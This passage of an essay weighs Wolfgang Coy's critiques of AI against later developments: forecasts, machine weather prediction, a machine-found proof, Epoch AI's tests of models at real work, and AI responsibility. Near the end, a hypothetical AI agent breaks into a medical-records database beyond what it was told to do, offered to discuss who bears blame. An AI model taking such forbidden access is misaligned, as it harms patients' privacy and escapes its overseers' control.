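This evidence supports Coy and Bonsiepen on the market and on the exaggerated name, but it is more mixed for Dreyfus. Many developers came to agree that they could not copy what goes on in an expert's head. They then stopped trying and aimed for "functional equivalence", a program that does the job in its own way. Frederichs and Rader cite the sociologist Thomas Malsch's comparison with the wheel, which replaces walking without imitating it. The case of the man at BASF also counts slightly against the view that skill and rules are incompatible, since the attempt to automate his skill improved it.

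Frederichs and Rader also criticise the critics, saying that debates over the liability of expert systems that decide on their own dealt with idealised systems that hardly existed. This was fair in 1993. But responsibility can be misplaced even without an autonomous machine, as long as people defer to the output. BASF's computing department was reluctant to hand out systems without a warning, which suggests that it took this possibility seriously.

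### Kant and the rule for applying rules

Coy returned to judgement in the second half of the 2009 essay. He writes that Kant saw thinking in the context of knowledge, moral and aesthetic evaluation, and action. In Coy's reading, reason regulates logical thinking, understanding makes analytical thinking possible, and judgement lets a person weigh the facts and the available options in order to act. Judgement starts from what a person perceives. It takes a lifetime of education, experience and practice to develop, and not everyone succeeds. Coy quotes Kant's remark that a lack of judgement is what people call stupidity and has no cure.

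He does not give Kant's reason for thinking that rules cannot replace judgement, which is in the same passage of the *Critique of Pure Reason*. A doctor may know the rule that a certain illness calls for a certain drug, but to use it she must recognise that her patient has that illness. A second rule could list the symptoms, but she would then have to recognise the symptoms, and a third rule would raise the same problem. Eventually she must apply a rule without a rule for applying it. According to Kant, this is why a doctor, a judge or a statesman can know excellent rules and still blunder.

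This is a better argument for judgement than any Coy makes himself, and it agrees well with Dreyfus's account of the expert driver. It is less clear whether it counts against machines. A computer's circuits carry out an instruction without consulting a further rule, so the regress stops there. Kant's argument therefore proves that rule-following must rest on something other than rules, but that something might be a mechanism. The argument still had force against the expert systems of the 1980s, because a person had to decide that a particular noise counted as "motor running at normal speed" before typing that in, but it has less force against a system that picks up the noise through its own microphone.

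Coy adds Kant's question "What is the human being?" and says that neither formal logic nor Informatik can answer it. He writes that every comparison with the computer only misleads, which is surprising because his essay starts by comparing a computing machine with a schoolchild.

### Undecidable questions

Coy moves from judgement to responsibility by way of the cybernetician Heinz von Foerster. Von Foerster called a machine trivial if it does exactly what it should, and liked to give Rolls-Royce engines as an example. Coy points out that a Turing machine is trivial in this sense at each step, although Turing showed that it is undecidable whether such machines ever finish.

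Von Foerster then extends the word "undecidable" to every interesting question. Coy concedes that this would be a trivial observation about the age of the universe or the existence of gods, but he thinks it becomes exciting when we have to act, such as when we decide whether to marry someone, have an operation or emigrate. No formalism forces an answer on us, so we are free to choose and therefore responsible for our choice. Coy writes that Turing's thesis dissolves in this imperative, along with some of the hopes of AI.

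The two kinds of undecidability are different, however. In logic, an infinite family of questions is undecidable if no single procedure answers all of them correctly. Each question may still have a right answer. A given machine either stops or runs for ever, whatever I choose. Whether to emigrate is a single question, and it is hard because the reasons on either side have no common measure, or because the answer depends partly on what I want my life to be. Nothing Turing proved about machines bears on this. Coy himself draws only an analogy, saying that the logical category is "mirrored" in the ethical one.

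Taken literally, the argument would also excuse people who should be held responsible. Calculating a child's dose of medicine from her weight is a decidable problem. If only undecidable questions carried responsibility, the nurse who gave the injection would have none, and neither would anyone else who acted on a computer's result. Coy plainly does not want that. The nurse is responsible because she acted and could have stopped to check, whether or not the question was decidable.

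The absence of a compelling formalism also does not explain why, as von Foerster says, "only we" can decide such questions. A program with a random-number generator can pick an option where no rule dictates one. Coy would say that the program has not decided anything, because it cannot take responsibility for the result. This is plausible, but it repeats his 1992 premise that machines bear no responsibility, and undecidability adds nothing to that premise.

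### Cars and conversations

In his 2016 talk Coy applied these ideas to self-driving cars. According to FIfF-Kommunikation's summary, he was appalled that television presented the ethics of computer-controlled systems as a choice between shooting down a full airliner and letting it crash into a full stadium. He objected to the idea that one could turn ethics into an algorithm. People want these devices, and the devices raise ethical questions, but that does not mean the answers must be algorithms. He also asked what happens when two cars from different parts of the world, with different ethics built in, meet on the road.

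The meeting of the two cars is a problem more for regulators than for philosophers. Countries already agree on which side to drive, and they could agree on this too. The objection about the missing step is sound, but it leaves engineers with a problem. A car about to crash will do something, and whoever wrote the braking software has settled what, even if they never thought about it. Coy's position can accommodate this if we say that the engineers and legislators made the decision beforehand and must answer for it, and that the car only carries it out.

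In the 2018 medal speech, Coy gives his most practical answer to how they should make it. Since 2009 an ethics group in the GI, the German computing society, has written one-page descriptions of conflicts at work for small groups to discuss. In Coy's experience, the three or four participants start by saying that everything is clear. Then someone asks one of them to explain, another objects that it was not like that, and the rest join in. One group, which included the GI's president, needed three quarters of an hour to establish what the case was about. They had no solution by then, but they had understood a good deal.

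The method aims at consensus and has four steps: outline the problem, describe the case openly, discuss it and sum up. Participants must argue logically, accept that there are facts and disclose their interests when asked, a condition Coy borrows from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Coy thinks reasoning by oneself is a major cause of faulty systems, because programmers misunderstand a specification or never find out that it was foolish. When he came across software that collects arguments on controversial topics from a search engine, he called the idea sick and said it would not work.

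His evidence for all this is experience in seminars, which he does not compare with groups that used another method. He also does not say what should happen when people of good will fail to agree. But the speech improves on the 2009 essay in one respect. Von Foerster's chooser decides freely and alone, and need only say what he wants. In the GI's discussions, people have to give reasons to others who may know something they have missed, which better describes how a hospital or a software team ought to reach a decision.

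### How close the three are

Others have grouped Coy with these critics for different reasons. The editors of the VDI's conference report name him with Winograd, Flores and the Dreyfus brothers among those who ask whether AI's picture of the human being fits the one in philosophy. Kreowski and Krieger base the link on early criticism of strong AI. These connections do not show that Coy made the same argument as Dreyfus or Weizenbaum, and he cites neither man in the 2009 essay.

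A program that passed sentence as well as the best judges, by any standard those judges accept, would be a problem for Dreyfus, at least if it worked from rules, because he said that this could not happen. Weizenbaum would not change his view and would still want the program kept out of the courtroom. Coy would still not conclude that the program thinks, since he never accepted performance as proof of thought. On whether to use it in court, he is closer to Weizenbaum, but he usually asks who will be responsible for the use of a program and seldom says that a whole class of tasks is forbidden. He comes closest to a prohibition when he rejects algorithmic ethics.

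Coy also cared less about AI than Dreyfus and Weizenbaum did. Dreyfus spent decades on its failures, and Weizenbaum feared what belief in it would do to people's idea of themselves. In 1992 Coy told the engineers that computers were dramatically changing the world of work, mainly by reorganising it, and that hardly any of the questions this raised were specific to AI. He expected more from networked media, and worried that people would lose the local ties that make ethics binding.

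## The case for machine intelligence and how Coy's forecasts fared

Several speakers at the 1992 symposium in Bonn defended AI, though they had already given up much of what Coy was attacking. The VDI's conference report contains Jörg Siekmann's review of his own forecasts, a round table on whether people are information-processing systems, and Otthein Herzog's reply to those who thought AI was dead.

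### Siekmann checks his own predictions

In 1984 Siekmann, who had joined the DFKI by the time of the symposium, wrote the federal research ministry an assessment of AI's prospects. He later thought he had judged the general direction well but had been badly wrong about how soon industry would adopt AI, typically by a factor of three to five. For instance, computers could take typed commands in ordinary language, but choosing from a menu with a mouse was faster, so for many uses a language interface wasn't worth the money.

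One forecast was too pessimistic. Siekmann had not expected rough machine translation until about 2000, because he assumed that a machine would have to understand a text fully before translating it. By 1992 such systems were already standard. There was a market for poor translations, and producing them did not require full understanding. This was an early success for weak AI, but it also supports Coy's view that useful output is not proof of thought.

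Siekmann also admitted that in his 1984 study he had assumed AI works with symbols and had missed neural networks. He now took seriously Rodney Brooks's robots, whose simple parts have no intelligence of their own but produce competent movement by communicating with each other. Perhaps, he said, intelligence comes from how a creature interacts with its surroundings and requires no abstract internal description of the world. Winograd and Flores had used a similar idea against AI, but Siekmann treated it as a research question, which suggests that critics who refute one theory of thinking may simply give AI researchers their next project.

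### The round table on strong AI

Gerhard Strube of Freiburg was the only member of the round table who openly defended strong AI. He relied on Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's 1976 hypothesis that a system can be intelligent if, and only if, it can form and transform symbols. Strube thought this was true of the core of cognition, by which he meant thinking, memory and language.

He agreed with Coy that thermostats do not think. He said a thinking system needs the right architecture and a minimum of complexity, although nobody could say how much. His example was consciousness, which he thought monitors what the system is doing and lets it try out an action in thought before carrying it out. If that is right, an engineer could in principle build something that does both.

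Strube also answered the objection that a machine's symbols are not about anything. He accepted the objection for an ordinary program on a desktop computer, whose only contact with the world is a keyboard and a screen. But he argued that a machine that could see, move and handle things would be directly connected to them, so its symbols could have meaning.

This is a better case for strong AI than the argument from performance. It also addresses Coy's claim, which he held to be true a priori, that a machine can say "I" but cannot mean it. Strube described how a machine might mean it, and nothing in Coy's talk rules this out. But Strube did not show that his conditions are sufficient, since a machine might monitor itself and rehearse its actions without having a self to which those actions belong.

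Günther Görz of Erlangen pressed him on this. Görz said that few people deny that cognition involves information processing, but proponents of strong AI claim that it is nothing else, and nobody had shown that. He added that neither the science of AI nor its applications needed the claim.

Rolf Eckmiller, who worked on neural computing in Düsseldorf, imagined a trial between a person who says we are all information-processing systems and one who denies it. He thought no individual was competent to decide the case, so each of us has to choose a working hypothesis. Biologists and doctors already assume that physics can describe living things completely, and he said the alternative would be to involve theologians permanently in their research. However, a storm also obeys physics, and nobody thinks it calculates its path, so Coy could accept Eckmiller's hypothesis and still deny that thinking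 is calculation.

The philosopher Sybille Krämer objected that information processing does not explain how a person comes to value something, though it does explain how a system pursues its goals in difficult circumstances. Someone buying a car could calculate which model best meets a list of requirements, but people usually choose one that suits their idea of themselves, and such a choice is neither correct nor incorrect. Krämer did not show that a machine could never do this, but the gap she identified is more specific than "judgement". Strube conceded something similar. He expected machine cognition to be inhuman because it would lack a human body and upbringing, and he called intelligent computers a different species.

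### Does AI disappear when it works?

In his talk Coy called it quite appropriate that the magazine *Byte* had asked "Is AI dead?". Herzog, a fellow computer scientist at Bremen, replied that the question was evidence of AI's success. He said object-oriented programming, which organises a program around the things it deals with, had moved from AI research into industry, where nobody called it AI any more. People who dictated text to a computer would likewise see the software only as a tool. Herzog expected a steady flow of such techniques, and current research to reach products in perhaps 20 years.

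Critics at the symposium made the same observation and drew the opposite conclusion. Jürgen Seetzen and G. Grube quoted the saying "If it works, it is not AI!" and suggested dropping the name, which they thought would do science no harm. Both sides counted successes in a way that suited their case. AI can never succeed if every success is reclassified as ordinary computer science, and it can hardly fail if it gets credit for every useful technique its researchers once worked on. Herzog was right that the research had been productive, but this defends only weak AI, because nobody supposes that techniques such as object-oriented programming make a machine think.

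A later defence of machine intelligence is that machines can learn. Dreyfus argued that experts have no rules to hand over, and opponents of his view now reply that this is a problem only for programs with hand-written rules. A language model learns from examples by adjusting an enormous collection of numbers called weights. In November 2026, researchers at several American universities described a model that improves by rewriting its own weights. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Puede una inteligencia artificial reescribirse a sí misma?* (2026), a post on a Spanish mathematics blog, connects this with a 1947 London lecture in which Turing imagined a machine that changes its own instructions as it learns.

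The reply also counters much of what Coy and Bonsiepen said about expert systems. It is weaker against Coy's argument about thinking, which does not depend on who wrote the rules. A defender of AI who wants to refute Coy still needs something like Strube's argument about architecture and contact with the world.

### The forecasts of 1992

Coy objected when the VDI's working group on the future described its scenarios as fictional, because people would read them as predictions anyway. He then ended his talk with his own predictions, some precise enough to check.

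Coy wrongly predicted that no more AI centres would open, and that the existing ones would turn into more or less good computer science workshops or disappear. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, a page from the federal research ministry (BMBF), the ministry funds six AI centres, of which only the DFKI existed in 1992. The others are in Berlin, Munich, Tübingen, Dresden/Leipzig and North Rhine-Westphalia. An OECD database entry, *Network of German Centres of Excellence for AI Research* (2025), lists the network as active.

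The new centres came late, so the forecast may have looked reasonable for a long time. The Berlin centre grew out of two earlier ones, and idw's *Die Kompetenzzentren im Überblick* says the ministry began funding one of them in 2014. The Munich centre began as a temporary project under a federal call of May 2017, according to DLR Projektträger, which manages research programmes for the government. In 1992 Coy treated neural computing as part of the same line of error as AI, so it is hard to defend his forecast by arguing that these centres mostly study machine learning rather than the rule-based AI of the 1980s.

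Coy's worst forecast was that in 30 years AI would be no more than a nostalgic memory. That period ended in September 2022. TU Dresden (2022) reported that the five newer centres began to receive permanent funding on 1 July of that year, with up to 50 million euros a year from the federal government, after an international panel had evaluated them in 2021.

His prediction about strong AI is harder to judge. He thought that mainstream computer science would drop it within the generation of scientists then working, much as the natural sciences had got over astrology. In 2021 Kreowski and Krieger judged its adherents to be by far the smaller camp, which supports him. But Görz had already said in 1992 that the field did not need strong AI, so it is unclear how widely the mainstream held it in the first place. The comparison with astrology now looks weak, because a leading AI company says it does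 not know whether its models have moral status.

Coy's most accurate forecast was that networked media would change the world even faster than the telephone and film had. The telephone took most of a century to become common in rich countries, whereas the web and the mobile phone spread through much of the world within about three decades. By 2016 Coy could compare an iPhone's performance with that of the Cray-1, a 1970s supercomputer that weighed 5.5 tonnes and cost several million dollars. He was wrong about at least one detail, expecting the last conventional record to be pressed in 1993.

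His prediction that networks would matter more than AI also held for many years. It is now much less clear that they do, and networks and AI are hard to separate because language models learned largely from online text. Some of his other predictions, including a delayed wave of rationalisation at work and the loss of local ties, are too vague to judge.

Ipke Wachsmuth, who presented the working group's scenarios, was more accurate about AI itself. His group thought it conceivable that within 30 years machines would gather knowledge from their own observations, use imprecise knowledge and diagnose their own mistakes. He also read out replies to an online survey about what AI would be like in 2025. One person expected speech recognition to be very good, widespread and no longer considered AI, which is close to what happened. Another expected the heads of large companies to trust their expert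 systems more than their human advisers.

### Weather forecasts and deep learning

Coy returned to prediction in his 2016 talk. According to FIfF-Kommunikation's summary, he criticised the belief, which he found common in boardrooms, that a firm with enough customer data no longer needs to program or understand mathematics. He said that large collections of data require heuristics, which often give a useful answer but do not guarantee a correct one, and that their predictions are vague.

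Coy judged the promise of big data by weather forecasting, which he had followed since his student days in Darmstadt, where meteorology belonged to the same department as mathematics. He said forecasters had asked for more sensors and computing power for decades, yet most admitted that nobody could predict the weather precisely more than 20 days ahead. Even tomorrow's forecast changed by the hour, he said. He did not see why big data should work better for customers, factories or roads.

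Coy found deep learning, the training of large neural networks, impressive at chess and Go. He was also fascinated that Google's own developers could not explain why their translation service had improved so much. But he thought it greatly exaggerated to say that such networks could predict reliably from large amounts of data and so make theories obsolete.

Weather was an odd test for this claim because the main forecasting models of 2016 calculated the movement of the atmosphere from the laws of physics. Their errors were little evidence of what a program could learn from data alone. Researchers have since trained neural networks on past weather, so the test is now fair.

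The networks have done very well at forecasting weather. In *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting*, Lam and colleagues (2023) tested Google DeepMind's GraphCast, which learned from about four decades of past weather. Its forecasts of up to ten days were more accurate than those of the European weather centre's main physics-based model on about 90% of the measures compared. In 2025 the US National Hurricane Center began working with Google DeepMind on AI forecasts of tropical storms.

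Coy was therefore too sceptical about reliable prediction. But a better ten-day forecast does not show that anyone can predict the weather a month ahead, so it does not refute his 20-day limit. His claims about theories are also better supported. Weather models of this kind are usually trained on records that physics-based models helped to compile, and a good forecast does not by itself explain why a storm turned north.

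A web search finds no comment by Coy on language models. His earlier arguments have to be tested against them without his help.

### Understanding: the invariant subspace problem

In December 2026 Anthropic published a proof by its model Claude that settles a famous question about linear operators. A linear operator moves the points of a space in a way that preserves addition and scaling. In a finite-dimensional space with complex coordinates, the operator always maps some line through the origin into itself. This line is an invariant subspace, and mathematicians use such subspaces to break complicated operators into simpler pieces.

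The question was whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space must similarly have a closed invariant subspace other than the zero point and the whole space. Infinite-dimensional Hilbert spaces are the most important kind of space in mathematical physics. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) recounts that Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced in 2013 that the answer was yes, but withdrew their proof after a gap came to light. Claude proved that the answer is no by constructing an operator with no such subspace.

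Claude's paper is five pages long. Claude had read a construction from a recent OpenAI result on a related but easier problem. OpenAI kept the blocks of its operator apart, whereas Claude linked copies of the same block through small disturbances. Claude built the operator as the limit of simpler ones on larger and larger finite spaces, then showed that assuming an invariant subspace leads to a contradiction.

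A machine can find a proof that specialists had sought for decades, and it can adapt someone else's idea to a harder problem. If that is what we mean by understanding mathematics, Claude understands mathematics. Coy can still reply, as he did about the thermostat, that doing better than a person is not proof of thinking, but this is less persuasive here. We can explain how a bending strip of metal controls the heating without referring to thought, while nobody has an equally simple explanation of how Claude found its construction.

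Coy, however, meant something more by thinking, including having a point of view, and the proof is no evidence about that. The way programs checked the proof also illustrates his idea of a formal symbol machine well. Anthropic supplied a version in Lean, a language in which a computer accepts a theorem only if every step follows from earlier ones. The checking program does not know what a Hilbert space is, and it cannot tell whether the formal statement expresses the problem mathematicians had in mind. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) reports a separate check that worked through the definitions and confirmed that the statement is the Hilbert-space problem. Making that comparison requires knowing what the signs mean, but the example does not show that only people can do it, because Claude also wrote about the problem in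 ordinary mathematical prose.

### Experience and judgement: Epoch's own work

Proofs are a favourable case for machines because a program can check them. The research group Epoch AI tested models on work that is harder to grade, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and held them to the standards it expects of its staff. Hong, Burnham and Bye reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* (October 2026) that the two best models averaged 65%.

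The following month, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 was 17 points ahead of it. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. Two Claude models did reach contractor level on one task, analysing a data centre.

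These weaknesses are close to what Coy means by a lack of judgement. A researcher who has all the facts but cannot tell which of them matter is like Kant's doctor, who knows the rules and still blunders. Two models with almost the same score on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks were 17 points apart on its real work, so standard tests evidently miss something that matters in a job.

But the results do not support Coy's stronger claim that no set of rules can replace judgement. The best average rose from 65% to 82% between the two reports, published about three weeks apart. A weakness that shrinks with each new model looks more like an engineering problem than a limit in principle. The test also cannot settle Krämer's objection. Epoch's staff decided what was worth doing and what counted as good work, so even a model that met their standard on every task would still have been pursuing their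 goals.

### Persons and responsibility

In August 2025 Anthropic let some of its Claude models end a conversation with a persistently abusive user. It intended this only for rare, extreme cases, and said it was highly uncertain whether its models had moral status. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, argued against this kind of concern in his essay *We must build AI for people; not to be a person* (2025). He wrote that there was no evidence existing AI systems were conscious, and warned that systems which merely seem conscious would lead people to campaign for their rights and welfare.

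Coy would presumably side with Suleyman about consciousness, since he held that machines do not become persons. But neither Anthropic's measure nor Suleyman's warning is evidence for or against his view. A company can take a precaution like Anthropic's without knowing that it is needed, and one might object to cruelty even towards a doll because of what it does to the person being cruel. Campaigns for the rights of machines could cause the trouble Suleyman warns of even if the machines did suffer. The main disagreement is over how sure anyone can be, since Anthropic treats the question as open, whereas Coy thought he could answer it without examining any particular machine.

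An AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, might break into a database of medical records while working for the company that built it. Blaming the agent would be pointless, since it has no money to compensate the patients and cannot answer for the decision to give it internet access. The patients would hold the company responsible, and on Coy's view they would be right to do so.

Coy's principle rules out holding the machine responsible, but it does not settle how responsibility is divided within the company. If no employee told the agent to break in, the blame might lie with the people who trained it, those who gave it internet access, those who should have been watching it, or the managers who approved the arrangement.
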